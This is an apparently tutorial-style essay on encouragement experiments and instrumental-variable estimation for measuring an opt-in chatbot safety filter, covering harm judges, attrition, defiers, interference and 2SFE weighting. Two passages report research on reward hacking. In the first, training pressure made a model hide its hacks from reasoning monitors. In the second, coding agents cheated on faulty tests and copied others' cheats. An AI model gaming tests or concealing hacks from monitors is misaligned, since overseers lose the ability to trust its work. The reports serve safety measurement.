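Suppose 6% of the compliers in cluster A receive a harmful output with or without the filter. The harmful answers that get past the filter are more veiled, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.50 for people using it. The judge correctly flags harmful outputs for 0.80 × 6% = 4.8% of the compliers without the filter and 0.50 × 6% = 3.0% with it. False alarms are the same in both cases, so the filter appears to reduce the share of compliers who receive a harmful output by 1.8 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

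If the same model serves as both filter and judge, the filter will look almost perfect, because the judge will classify whatever the filter lets through as harmless.

Google found a real case of an intervention hiding behaviour without removing it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, not part of any production model, training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure made the model mention its hacks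 less.

A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks could have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. Counting hacking words would have made the intervention look very successful. Because the intervention was in training, the result doesn't show how often an optional filter has the same effect on a judge, but a developer can't assume that a filter never does.

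Judging errors can also make the feature look worse than it is. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take audio, reports a test in which a judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers but missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. All 43 wrongly flagged answers began with a clear refusal and went on to explain the danger or suggest an alternative. A filter that produces more refusals of this kind would cause more false alarms among the people using it.

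### How accurate model judges are

Recent tests against human labels have had very mixed results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) compares a dedicated classifier with three small general-purpose models on 596 answers. The specificities below follow from its reported precision and accuracy, and the last column applies the formula above.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | A true −4 points would be read as |
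|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | −3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.87 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.99 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.99 | −0.2 |

Current large models would probably do better than the bottom three in the table, which date from 2024. But the table is a good reason not to trust a judge just because its flags are usually right. Human labellers agreed with 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's flags, yet the model missed five out of six harmful answers.

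Published error rates also need careful reading, because their denominators vary. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, which missed 26 harms in 270 answers. Most studies would divide by the harmful answers alone. The paper's other figures imply about 195 of those, so the judge missed roughly 13% of them.

A judge that works well in one deployment may also fail in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that judges' accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the answer and what kind of attack prompted it, and is close to chance in some settings. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit content such as violence. If s + c − 1 is 0.8 in a general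 chat app and 0.4 in a bank's assistant, a filter that cuts harm by 4 points in both will seem twice as effective in the chat app.

### Checking and correcting the judge

The judge should be a different model from the filter, preferably trained on different labels. Its input should include what the user saw, but not which half of the study the user was in or whether the filter was on. Human reviewers should then label a random sample of users from both halves of every cluster under the same conditions.

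The main difficulty is finding the harms that the judge misses. In the unencouraged half of cluster A, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 misses 480 users among the nearly 28,000 it doesn't flag. Reviewers who check 1,000 unflagged users would find about 17 of the missed users. The developer can sample flagged and unflagged users at different rates and weight each group back to its true size.

It should also sample adopters heavily. In the example of the useless filter, the judge's sensitivity is 0.50 among adopters, but they are only a tenth of the encouraged half, so the sensitivity for that half as a whole is 0.78. Reliably distinguishing 0.78 from 0.80 would take about 5,200 harmed users from each half, and cluster A has only 2,400. Comparing adopters with everyone else needs far fewer labels because the difference between 0.50 and 0.80 is much larger.

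With these error rates, the developer can turn the first formula round:

true rate = (recorded rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges. Jiang and Ding show that, in an instrumental-variable study, one can correct each half with its own s and c, then subtract and divide by the first stage as usual. Where the labels allow, the developer can correct adopters and non-adopters separately and add up the results within each half. For the useless filter, the recorded rate among adopters is 3.94%, including false alarms, and the correction gives the true rate, (3.94% − 1%) / 0.49 = 6%.

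Using one shared correction takes less work but can give very wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models' accuracy on biology questions, where one was actually 4.8 points better. A shared correction made the better model look 33 points worse (95% confidence interval 19 to 49 points worse), because the judge was much better at marking the other model's answers. The judge's raw verdicts were less wrong, putting the better model 12.7 points behind.

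Fiedler gets better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate for everyone − judge's rate in the sample).

λ is larger when the judge agrees well with the reviewers and close to zero when the judge is useless, so a bad judge adds little to the human labels and does little harm to the estimate. The method needs labels from each group separately. In the biology comparison, it got the direction of the gap right but estimated its size at about 15 points, so it doesn't correct for a judge that is poor enough.

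The error rates are estimates too, so the uncertainty in the final result should include the uncertainty in those rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge whose sensitivity was estimated from only 70 cases, by redrawing both the error rates and the data 10,000 times. Human labels are also imperfect. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, two safety experts labelling the same answers had an agreement score of 0.69, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

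### Rates per conversation

Companies often report the share of conversations that contain something harmful. This is a poor outcome measure for an experiment, because the feature may change how many conversations people have. Suppose 1,000 users have ten conversations each, and 100 of those 10,000 conversations are harmful, a rate of 1%. With a new feature, they like the product more and have twenty conversations each, and 150 of those 20,000 are harmful. The rate has fallen to 0.75%, but the number of harmful conversations has risen by half.

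A feature can greatly change how much people use an app. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) randomised 54 people between two versions of an exercise app, and those given the version with an AI coach spent more than five times as long in the app as the others. A safety filter might well reduce use. If it annoys people and they give up on harmless conversations, the number of harmful outputs per conversation can rise even as the total falls. A refusal can also prompt the user to start a new chat and try again, which adds a conversation without adding a user.

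The harmful-output rate is the share of users assigned to each half who meet at least one harmful output. The feature can't change how many users are assigned. If it leads people to use the product more, and more of them meet a harmful output as a result, that increase is part of its effect. Heavier use also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, which is another reason to measure its errors per user. The rate doesn't capture repeated harm, so it stays the same if a filter cuts someone's harmful outputs from ten to one. The average number of harmful outputs per assigned user would reflect that drop, so it is a useful second outcome.

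### Users who leave

The calculation has to include everyone in the lottery, even people who never open the app again. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) explains that restricting the analysis based on something the treatment affects, such as whether people keep using the app, introduces bias even when assignment was random.

Dropping closed accounts can make the useless filter appear to reduce harm, even with a perfect judge. In each half of cluster A, 2,400 users receive a harmful output, including 180 compliers. The filter irritates people who discuss sensitive subjects, and 500 of the encouraged compliers close their accounts, including 120 of the 180 who received a harmful output. If the developer drops closed accounts, the encouraged half has 2,280 harmed users out of 29,500, or 7.73%, against 8.0% in the other half. The first stage is 2,500 / 29,500, or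 8.5 points. Dividing the difference in harm by the first stage, the developer would estimate that the filter cuts harm among compliers by 3.2 points.

The study period should begin on the day of assignment for everyone. If it began when an adopter switched the filter on, the count would leave out that adopter's earlier harmful outputs but keep those from the same period for compliers in the other half. The developer can leave out people who never reached the screen where the banner appears, as long as it logs visits to that screen in both halves and the banner can't affect who gets there.

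Someone who closes an account receives no more harmful outputs from this product, so the developer can keep their record up to that date and count the harmful outputs in it without adjustment. Detecting harm from whatever chatbot they use next would require a follow-up survey of people who left, from both the encouraged and unencouraged halves.

Deleted records are harder to deal with. If privacy rules require the developer to erase a closed account's conversations, it should ask whether it may keep an anonymous tally of assignment, adoption and harm. Losing even a few outcomes matters when the first stage is small. If 300 of cluster A's 30,000 encouraged users have no recorded outcome, the harm rate for that half would be 1 percentage point higher if all of them were harmed than if none were. Dividing by a first stage of 0.10 widens that to a 10-point range for the LATE, whose true value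 is 4 points.

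## Checking the assumptions behind the instrument

With good records, the developer can estimate the ITT and first stage correctly, but their ratio is the LATE only if the encouragement is a valid instrument. Even if the encouragement is assigned at random, the message could still change behaviour in ways other than through use of the filter, discourage some users from using the filter, or affect people who never received it.

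### Whether the lottery worked

Problems can arise even after a fair random draw. A manager might move the keenest staff into the encouraged group, or a bug might drop some encouraged accounts from the records. The easiest check is to count the users in each group. If the developer tosses a coin for each of cluster A's 60,000 users, the number encouraged should fall between about 29,760 and 30,240 95% of the time. A split of 30,600 to 29,400 almost certainly means something has gone wrong.

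The developer should then compare the two halves on things it recorded before the lottery, such as hours of use and past harmful outputs. It should compare them within each cluster, because opposite differences in two clusters can cancel out when pooled. Pooling can also make a fair lottery look faulty if the chance of winning varies between groups. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, discuss the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which began in 2008 with a state lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). In the survey that measured the results, a person's chance of being a lottery winner depended on their household size and survey wave. Winners and losers overall can therefore differ in ways that matter for health, and the fair comparison is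 between people with the same household size and wave.

Some imbalance will appear by luck. With three clusters and eight traits there are 24 comparisons, and about one of them will look significant at the 5% level even if nothing is wrong. A simple remedy is to simulate the lottery 10,000 times, record the largest imbalance each time, and see whether the largest actual imbalance is unusual by comparison.

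These checks won't detect whether an engineer has reused the same random split for another experiment. The encouraged half might then also get a new model, and the two halves would still look alike before launch. The developer has to check its list of running experiments for this overlap.

### When the message itself makes people careful

The exclusion restriction is harder to defend, because even a plainly worded banner may make some of the users who ignore it more careful about what they ask. Call the average direct effect of the message γ, taken over all encouraged users. The ITT is then the sum of two parts:

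ITT = π × LATE + γ.

Dividing by the first stage gives

estimate = LATE + γ / π.

A direct effect of −0.1 points with a 10% first stage therefore moves the estimate by −0.1 / 0.10 = −1 point. In an app with cluster A's figures, the developer would report an effect of −4 points when the true effect was −3. Cluster A's harmful-output rate is 8%, so the message would have this direct effect if it spared just one in eighty of the people who would otherwise have met a harmful output.

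Most of this bias comes from people who never use the filter. *OpenCollab* (2026), a paper on teams of AI coding agents, shows that if nobody adopts without encouragement, the bias from non-adopters is δ(1 − α)/α, where δ is the message's average effect on them and α is the share of encouraged users who adopt. With δ = −0.1 and α = 0.10, this bias is −0.9 points. The remaining −0.1 is the message's direct effect on the compliers. By the same formula, if δ might be as large as 0.1 in magnitude, more than a sixth of encouraged users must adopt to keep the bias from non-adopters below half a point.

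If the encouragement affects harmful outputs directly, it biases the estimate much less when it is a preset than when it is a banner. If a preset raises use of the feature by 65 percentage points, a direct effect of −0.1 points moves the estimate by only 0.15 points.

*Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) points out that, for the ordinary ratio, the direct effect must equal the ITT to account for the whole result. In cluster A the ITT is −0.4 points, so a sceptic would have to believe that the banner alone protected one in twenty of the users who would otherwise have met a harmful output. The developer can also report a range for the LATE. If it thinks the banner directly changed the outcome, in either direction, for at most 0.2% of users, the range is −6 to −2 points. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives tighter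 ranges of this kind for violations of both exclusion and monotonicity.

### Do safety messages change behaviour?

Two recent field studies suggest that it is easier to make users more aware of risks than to change what they do. In the first, 45 frequent chatbot users installed *Safety Nudges*, the tool that flags risky parts of a conversation. The tool recorded its flags without showing them for one week and showed them for another. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said it had made them more aware of potential harms. In their first message after a flagged answer, users asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time when the flag was hidden and 10.8% of the time when it was visible, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

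In the second, *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities and invited people whose comments had been removed as toxic to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. The 893 who agreed were randomly assigned to a chatbot conversation or to a control group without one. Many of the conversations went surprisingly well, with users admitting fault or asking for advice. But over the month after the removed comment, the groups did not differ significantly in how toxic their comments were, how much they posted, or whether moderators removed anything else.

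If talking to people about their own conduct has no measurable effect on it, a one-line banner probably won't have much effect either. Users of *Safety Nudges* also saw about 24 separate warnings each in the second week, far more than any sensible encouragement would include.

I would not rely heavily on these studies if I were the developer's statistician. *Safety Nudges* had no control group, so its comparison of the two weeks also reflects anything else that changed between them. The Reddit experiment had a control group, but it measured what people wrote in public, whereas the outcome here is what a chatbot shows them. Both studies are also far too small to detect the effects that matter. Detecting a direct effect of 0.1 percentage points on a rate of 8% would take more than a million users in each group.

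The direct effect could also go the other way. In *Safety Nudges*, users reported checking answers less often during the week when the flags were visible, and several described the tool as a safety net. If users relax because they have the filter on, that is part of the filter's effect. But if a user sees the banner, leaves the filter off, and assumes the app is now safer, this violates the assumption that the banner affects outcomes only through the filter. That would make the filter look less effective than it is.

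### Designs that remove the direct effect

Neutral wording keeps the direct effect small. The developer can reduce it further by sending the other half a placebo message with the same length, position and tone that offers nothing to switch on. A field experiment on voting in the 2010 US elections did something similar, sending some households an official letter reassuring them that their ballots were secret and others a letter of the same length about how elections are run. For a chatbot, the placebo might be a note on how the company tests its models.

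With a placebo, the developer doesn't have to measure the direct effect. If the offer and the placebo make people equally careful, that carefulness cancels out when the developer compares the two groups, whatever its size. But a placebo can't reproduce the information in the offer itself, because telling people that a stricter filter exists also tells them that there are harmful outputs to filter.

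If the message has two parts that can be sent separately, a factorial design randomises each part independently. In this invented example, the filter's true effect on compliers is −3 points, and a warning about chatbots lowers everyone's harm rate by 0.1.

| Message | Adopted the filter | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.0% |
| Warning only | 0% | 7.9% |
| Offer only | 10% | 7.7% |
| Warning and offer | 10% | 7.6% |

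Comparing the last row with the first gives −4, which is wrong. Comparing the last row with "warning only" gives −3, as does comparing "offer only" with no message.

The example is simple because the warning doesn't change who accepts the offer. *Interacting Treatments with Endogenous Takeup* (Kormos, Lieli and Huber, 2024) studies what happens when it does. The data come from a college that randomly offered first-year students tutoring, money for good grades, both or neither, and the analysis had to allow for students who would turn down one offer because they had also received the other. If the warning did change who accepts, and the two correct comparisons in the table came out at −3 and −5, the developer couldn't easily tell whether the warning makes the filter work better or attracts people who benefit more from the filter.

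Some users can't change whether they use the filter, for instance because their employer has locked it on. The developer can show a random half of them the same banner, and any difference in harm between the two halves must then come from the banner itself. However, these users may react differently from everyone else, and there may be too few of them to detect a small effect.

An easier check is to look at harms the filter doesn't cover. If the filter blocks only sexual content, but encouraged users also get fewer dangerous answers about medicines, the message has probably changed what people ask.

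### Users who do the opposite

Psychologists use the word "reactance" for the urge to resist being told what to do. Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity*, lists the deployment of AI systems, along with religion and politics, as a field where it may be common. Some of the Reddit users certainly resented advice from a bot, and many found it condescending. Tone mattered too. In the first wave of that study, invitations referred directly to the removed comment and about 20% of people accepted. A gentler second wave got about 9%. But 29% of the first wave's conversations contained hostility, against 11% of the second's. (The chatbots' instructions also changed between waves, so the invitation may not explain all of the difference.)

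A user who would never have turned the filter on is a never-taker, not a defier, even if the encouragement annoys them. Defiers would have turned it on without encouragement, so their share can't exceed the adoption rate among unencouraged users, which is zero in cluster A.

In an app where 5% of users adopt unprompted and 15% do so when prompted, there could be some. Write F for their share. The estimate is then

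effect on compliers + (F / π) × (effect on compliers − effect on defiers).

With 12% compliers, 2% defiers, and effects of −4 and −8 points respectively, this gives −4 + 0.2 × 4 = −3.2. If the filter helped both groups equally, the second term would be zero and defiers would not bias the estimate. Equal effects may be unlikely, since defiers sought out the filter themselves and may need it more.

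Caro-Burnett proposes a way to live with defiers by using two messages. The developer splits its users at random into two groups and runs a separate encouragement experiment in each, with different wording. It then divides the difference between the two ITTs by the difference between the two first stages. Suppose that a plain message and a pushy one have these effects in the app just described:

| | Plain message | Pushy message |
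|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 12% | 8% |
| Defiers | 2% | 4% |
| First stage | 10 points | 4 points |
| ITT | −0.32 points | 0 |
| ITT / first stage | −3.2 points | 0 |

Analysing the pushy message alone gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the filter works. Combining the two messages gives (−0.32 − 0) / (0.10 − 0.04) = −5.3 points. This is a proper weighted average of the effects on compliers (−4, with weight two thirds) and defiers (−8, with weight one third). The weights reflect how many people of each kind respond differently to the two messages.

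The method requires one message to produce at least as many compliers as the other and no more defiers, and the messages must differ in at least one of these numbers. The exclusion restriction must also hold for both messages, and the average effect on each kind of person must be the same whichever message they get. The developer can see each message's first stage but not the shares of compliers and defiers behind it, so it has to use what it knows about the wording to argue that the condition on compliers and defiers holds.

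That argument can easily be wrong. Suppose the pushy message persuades more people and also annoys more, as the blunter Reddit invitation perhaps did, and produces 15% compliers and 4% defiers. Its first stage is 11 points and its ITT is −0.28. The formula now gives (−0.32 + 0.28) / (0.10 − 0.11) = +4 points, so a filter that protects everybody appears to cause harm.

Caro-Burnett's own examples have the same weakness. One reanalyses data on letters that a South African lender sent to 58,168 potential borrowers, to estimate how applying to that lender affects the chance of borrowing elsewhere. With a low interest rate as the only instrument, the estimate is +10 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Adding a second instrument, whether the letter left out a comparison with a competitor's loan, changes the estimate to −39 points, which fits the theory that one loan replaces another.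 But including the comparison barely changed how many people applied. It may have attracted some borrowers and repelled as many others, as the method requires, or hardly anyone may have noticed it.

Writing a message to discourage people from using a safety feature is also somewhat odd. A developer that has already tested two wordings for other reasons could try the calculation as a check. Otherwise it would do better to pick wording that doesn't annoy people.

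### Users and agents who affect one another

The assumption that users don't affect one another's outcomes may be close to true when isolated individuals use a chatbot, but it often isn't in a school or company. Pupils share prompts, and an employee may paste a harmful answer into a document that everyone reads.

AI agents that work from a shared record can affect one another much more strongly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway. Other agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the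 file contained only honest work.

Agents often cheated after seeing another agent's cheat, even when a reviewer had caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

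Not every model behaved this way; Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. In the networks, the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem. The figures can't be used to predict how often agents copy one another in ordinary use, but they make "no interference" a bad default assumption for agents that share files.

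Copying between agents can hide a safety feature's effect in an encouragement study. In a hypothetical team, sixteen employees each run an agent that writes to a shared repository. The feature stops an agent from inventing a cheat but not from copying one. Each agent without it has a 7% chance of inventing a cheat, the same rate as Vaid's lone agents. The chance that a cheat gets into the repository is 69% if no agent has the feature (1 − 0.93¹⁶), 44% if half have it, and zero if all do. When half have it, agents with and without the feature copy any cheat that gets in. A comparison within teams would therefore find hardly any difference in copying, even though giving everyone the feature would have left nothing to copy.

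Randomising whole teams, or pairs of them, would capture this effect, but it wouldn't separate what the feature does for its user from what it does for colleagues. Two-stage randomisation can do that. *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2021) credits the design to Hudgens and Halloran in 2008. The developer first draws lots among the teams to decide what share of each it will encourage, say a quarter or three quarters. It then draws lots among the users in each team. An invented set of harm rates shows how to read the result:

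| | Encouraged users | Other users | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with a quarter encouraged | 7.5% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Teams with three quarters encouraged | 7.0% | 7.5% | 7.1% |

Encouraged users have a harm rate half a point lower than their teammates who got no message, in both kinds of team. Because of interference, users who got no message also have a rate half a point lower in teams where three quarters of users were encouraged than in teams where a quarter were. Raising the share from a quarter to three quarters therefore cuts a team's harm rate by three quarters of a point, compared with a quarter of a point if there were no interference.

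This design deliberately varies the share of users encouraged in each team, and equal shares are what make pooled 2SLS safe. The developer should therefore estimate the effect of a user's own adoption within teams. The design also needs many teams, because the comparison between the two kinds of team relies on teams being assigned at random.

Estimating the effects of *adoption* from these differences requires a further assumption, and Kormos and colleagues review several versions. The simplest, from Kang and Imbens in 2016, is that each person's adoption depends only on their own encouragement. The ratio within a team is then still the effect of a complier's own adoption, given how widely the people around them use the filter. The developer can test this assumption by checking in the records whether unencouraged users adopt the filter more often in teams where it encouraged more people.

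### What adoption and harm counts can rule out

Independence, exclusion and monotonicity together imply predictions the developer can test. The simplest is that encouragement should never lower adoption, in any cluster or in any group that existed before the lottery. A negative first-stage estimate in a small cluster may only be noise, but a clearly negative first stage means defiers outnumber compliers in that cluster or group.

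People who opened the settings page shortly before the study are a good group to check, because they are the most likely to adopt the feature unprompted and therefore the most likely to be defiers. Słoczyński and colleagues note that researchers tend to choose such groups ad hoc, and recommend software that uses machine learning to search for them. They also suggest an estimator that allows for defiers as long as no cluster contains both defiers and compliers.

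A second set of predictions, which Balke and Pearl published in 1997, uses adoption and harm together. Among encouraged users, the number who adopted the filter *and* were harmed should be at least as large as among the same number of unencouraged users. The same goes for those who adopted and weren't harmed. For people who didn't adopt, the order is reversed, and the unencouraged half should have at least as many in each category. Cluster A, with 30,000 users in each half, passes all four tests:

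| | Encouraged | Not encouraged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted, harmed | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Adopted, not harmed | 2,940 | 0 | 2,940 |
| Did not adopt, harmed | 2,220 | 2,400 | 180 |
| Did not adopt, not harmed | 24,780 | 27,600 | 2,820 |

Always-takers and never-takers appear equally in both halves and cancel out, so each difference is a number of compliers and can't be negative. The first two rows sort the compliers by their outcomes with the filter, and the last two by their outcomes without it.

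Suppose the banner had dared people to test the chatbot's limits, and 2,500 of the encouraged non-adopters had met a harmful output. The third difference would be −100. No group can contain −100 compliers, so either the result is due to chance or at least one of the assumptions is false. Formal tests account for chance, and the developer should run them in each cluster, because a violation in one cluster can be canceled out in the total.

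Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. The banner might make non-adopters more careful, as discussed earlier. Even if it protected all 2,220 who were harmed, the encouraged half would contain 27,000 unharmed non-adopters, still fewer than the other half's 27,600, so that test would pass. The third row would also pass, with 2,400 against zero. Cluster A would pass all four tests even though its estimate was wrong by more than 70 points.

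The test has so little power here because the 3,000 compliers, almost all unharmed without the filter, leave a wide margin in the last row, which masks the violation. If the banner had persuaded only 300 people, protecting about 300 non-adopters would be enough to fail the test. Słoczyński and colleagues make the general point that passing is especially uninformative when the first stage is strong, and that with perfect compliance the inequalities hold automatically. Defiers can also go undetected, because the counts reveal them only where they outnumber compliers with the same outcome.

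## Estimating the effect with cluster fixed effects

In a single cluster, the developer estimates the LATE by dividing the ITT by the first stage. With several clusters, it wants one estimate for users who differ in how often they encounter harmful outputs, how readily they adopt the filter and how much the filter helps them. 2SFE, the regression with an indicator for every cluster, produces this estimate using only comparisons within clusters. Economists call the indicators "fixed effects" because each absorbs whatever the users in its cluster share, such as the product or the employer.

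### Three deployments

The example now has three invented deployments. Cluster A is the consumer chat app, cluster B is a coding assistant for one company's staff, and cluster C is a tutoring service. The company lets the developer show the prompt to only 20% of its staff. The tutoring service wants every pupil to see the prompt but agrees to 80%.

| | A: consumer chat | B: coding assistant | C: tutoring |
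|---|---|---|---|
| Users (n) | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Encouraged share (e) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| First stage (π) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Harm rate without encouragement | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Cluster LATE | −4 points | −0.5 points | −2 points |

There are no always-takers in any of the clusters, and the developer draws exactly the stated share of users in each.

In cluster B, half of the 6,000 encouraged users adopt the filter, which cuts their harm rate by half a point on average. The ITT is therefore −0.25 points, so 0.75% of encouraged users, or 45 people, meet a harmful output. The same arithmetic in the other clusters gives the counts that the developer would see:

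| | Encouraged | Adopters | Harmed | Not encouraged | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 3,000 | 2,280 | 30,000 | 2,400 |
| B | 6,000 | 3,000 | 45 | 24,000 | 240 |
| C | 8,000 | 2,400 | 272 | 2,000 | 80 |
| All | 44,000 | 8,400 | 2,597 | 56,000 | 2,720 |

### The calculation step by step

1. Within each cluster, average Z (encouragement), D (adoption) and Y (harm) over all users.
2. Subtract these averages from each user's own Z, D and Y.
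3. Multiply each user's deviation in Z by their deviation in Y, and add up the products over all users in all clusters.
4. Do the same with the deviations in Z and D.
5. Divide the sum from step 3 by the sum from step 4.

Dividing the two sums by the number of users gives the within-cluster covariances of Z with Y and of Z with D. This division is unnecessary because the number of users cancels in the last step.

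In cluster A, the averages are 0.5 for Z, 0.05 for D and 0.078 for Y. An encouraged user who adopts the filter and receives no harmful output deviates from them by 0.5, 0.95 and −0.078. This user adds 0.5 × −0.078 = −0.039 to the first sum and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 to the second.

The 2SFE formula given earlier is a shortcut that centres only Z. It gives the same sums because the deviations in Z add up to zero within each cluster. Each harmed user then counts for their deviation in Z, and so does each adopter:

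| | Deviation in Z: encouraged / others | Sum for harm | Sum for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 / −0.5 | 1,140 − 1,200 = −60 | 1,500 |
| B | +0.8 / −0.2 | 36 − 48 = −12 | 2,400 |
| C | +0.2 / −0.8 | 54.4 − 64 = −9.6 | 480 |
| All | | −81.6 | 4,380 |

The 2SFE estimate is −81.6 / 4,380 = −0.0186, or −1.86 points. Each row gives that cluster's own LATE. For example, the LATE in cluster A is −60 / 1,500 = −0.04, or −4 points.

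Two-stage least squares is named for an equivalent calculation with two regressions. The first regresses D on Z and the cluster indicators, and gives a 20.5-point effect of encouragement on adoption. The second regresses Y on the adoption predicted by the first, again with the cluster indicators. The 20.5-point effect doesn't match the true effect in any of the three clusters (10, 50 and 30 points). This doesn't make the estimate wrong, because the regression averages the clusters' ITTs with the same weights. That average is −0.38 points, and −0.38 / 0.205 is again −1.86.

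For the same reason, the developer doesn't need a logistic model just because harm is a yes-or-no outcome. The calculation uses only differences in rates, and Zhao and colleagues show that the result can be interpreted causally even if the regression doesn't describe the outcome correctly.

Both regressions have to include the indicators. An analyst who runs the two stages by hand and leaves the indicators out of the first would get an estimate of −2.00 points here. Software for two-stage least squares avoids this error if the analyst lists the indicators among both the instruments and the explanatory variables.

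Regressing harm on adoption and the cluster indicators, without using the encouragement, is also not enough, because it would bring back self-selection within each cluster. In cluster A, it would give −6.1 points instead of −4.

### Why the result is a weighted average

Zhao and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, 2SFE approaches a weighted average of the cluster LATEs. Each cluster's weight is proportional to

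n(1 − φ)e(1 − e)π,

and the weights add up to one. The new symbol, φ, is the average correlation between the assignments of users in the same cluster. It is zero in the example because the developer fixes the encouraged shares exactly.

The proof starts inside one cluster. Let μ be the average outcome its users would have without encouragement, and τ the cluster's LATE. Under the exclusion restriction and monotonicity, encouragement changes the outcomes of compliers only. They are a fraction π of the cluster, and their outcomes change by τ on average. Given who received the encouragement,

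average Y = μ + Z × π × τ

average D = share of always-takers + Z × π.

Now multiply both lines by Z − Z̄, where Z̄ is the encouraged share, and add up over the cluster's users. The first term on each right-hand side is the same for everyone in the cluster, so it drops out. In the second term, the sum of (Z − Z̄) × Z equals the sum of (Z − Z̄)². Call that sum S. Then

expected sum of (Z − Z̄) × Y = S × π × τ

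expected sum of (Z − Z̄) × D = S × π.

The baseline μ has gone, so it no longer matters that cluster A's users meet eight times as much harm as cluster B's. Adding up the clusters and dividing gives

2SFE ≈ sum of (S × π × τ) / sum of (S × π),

which is an average of the τ's with weights S × π.

If the developer fixes the encouraged share exactly, Z̄ equals e. Each of the ne encouraged users in a cluster then adds (1 − e)² to S, and each of the n(1 − e) others adds e², so S equals ne(1 − e). If Z̄ instead varies around e by chance, S is smaller on average by n times the variance of Z̄. That variance is φe(1 − e), which gives the factor 1 − φ.

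| | n × e(1 − e) × π | Weight | Cluster LATE | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 1,500 | 0.342 | −4 | −1.37 |
| B | 30,000 × 0.16 × 0.50 = 2,400 | 0.548 | −0.5 | −0.27 |
| C | 10,000 × 0.16 × 0.30 = 480 | 0.110 | −2 | −0.22 |
| All | 4,380 | 1 | | −1.86 |

With three large clusters, the developer could calculate each cluster's LATE and average them, but this can fail when clusters are small. In a class of 20 pupils, perhaps none of the ten encouraged pupils adopts the filter, and by chance one fewer of them than of the other ten meets a harmful output. The class's own ratio then has a denominator of zero and can't be calculated. 2SFE sums across classes before it divides, so this class contributes −0.5 to the sum for harm and nothing to the sum for adoption. Over hundreds of classes, such chance differences largely cancel.

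### What drives the weights

The product of n and π is the number of compliers. Cluster B has half as many users as cluster A but 15,000 compliers to A's 6,000, because a much larger share of its staff respond to the prompt. A cluster where nobody responds gets no weight, however large it is.

The factor e(1 − e), the variance of Z, is largest when the developer prompts half the cluster. Słoczyński and colleagues point out that giving more weight to evenly split groups can improve precision if the effect is the same in all of them. When effects differ, this weighting makes the estimate depend on an administrative detail, the share of each group that is prompted. If the company had let the developer prompt only 2% of its staff, the 2SFE estimate would have been −3.13 points instead of −1.86, with the same filter and the same people.

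A cluster's weight does not depend on the amount of harm in it. Without encouragement, cluster A would contain 4,800 of the 5,500 users who encounter a harmful output (87%), but it gets 34% of the weight. Cluster B would contain 5% of these users and gets 55% of the weight. The developer may well prefer a different weighting.

The factor 1 − φ matters mainly in small clusters. To find φ, take every pair of users in the cluster, including each user paired with themselves, and average the correlations between their assignments. The method of randomisation determines the result:

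| How the developer picks whom to encourage | φ | 1 − φ |
|---|---|---|
| It draws an exact share of the cluster's n users | 0 | 1 |
| It tosses a coin for each of the n users | 1/n | 1 − 1/n |
| It tosses a coin for each of k equal groups | 1/k | 1 − 1/k |
| It tosses one coin for the whole cluster | 1 | 0 |

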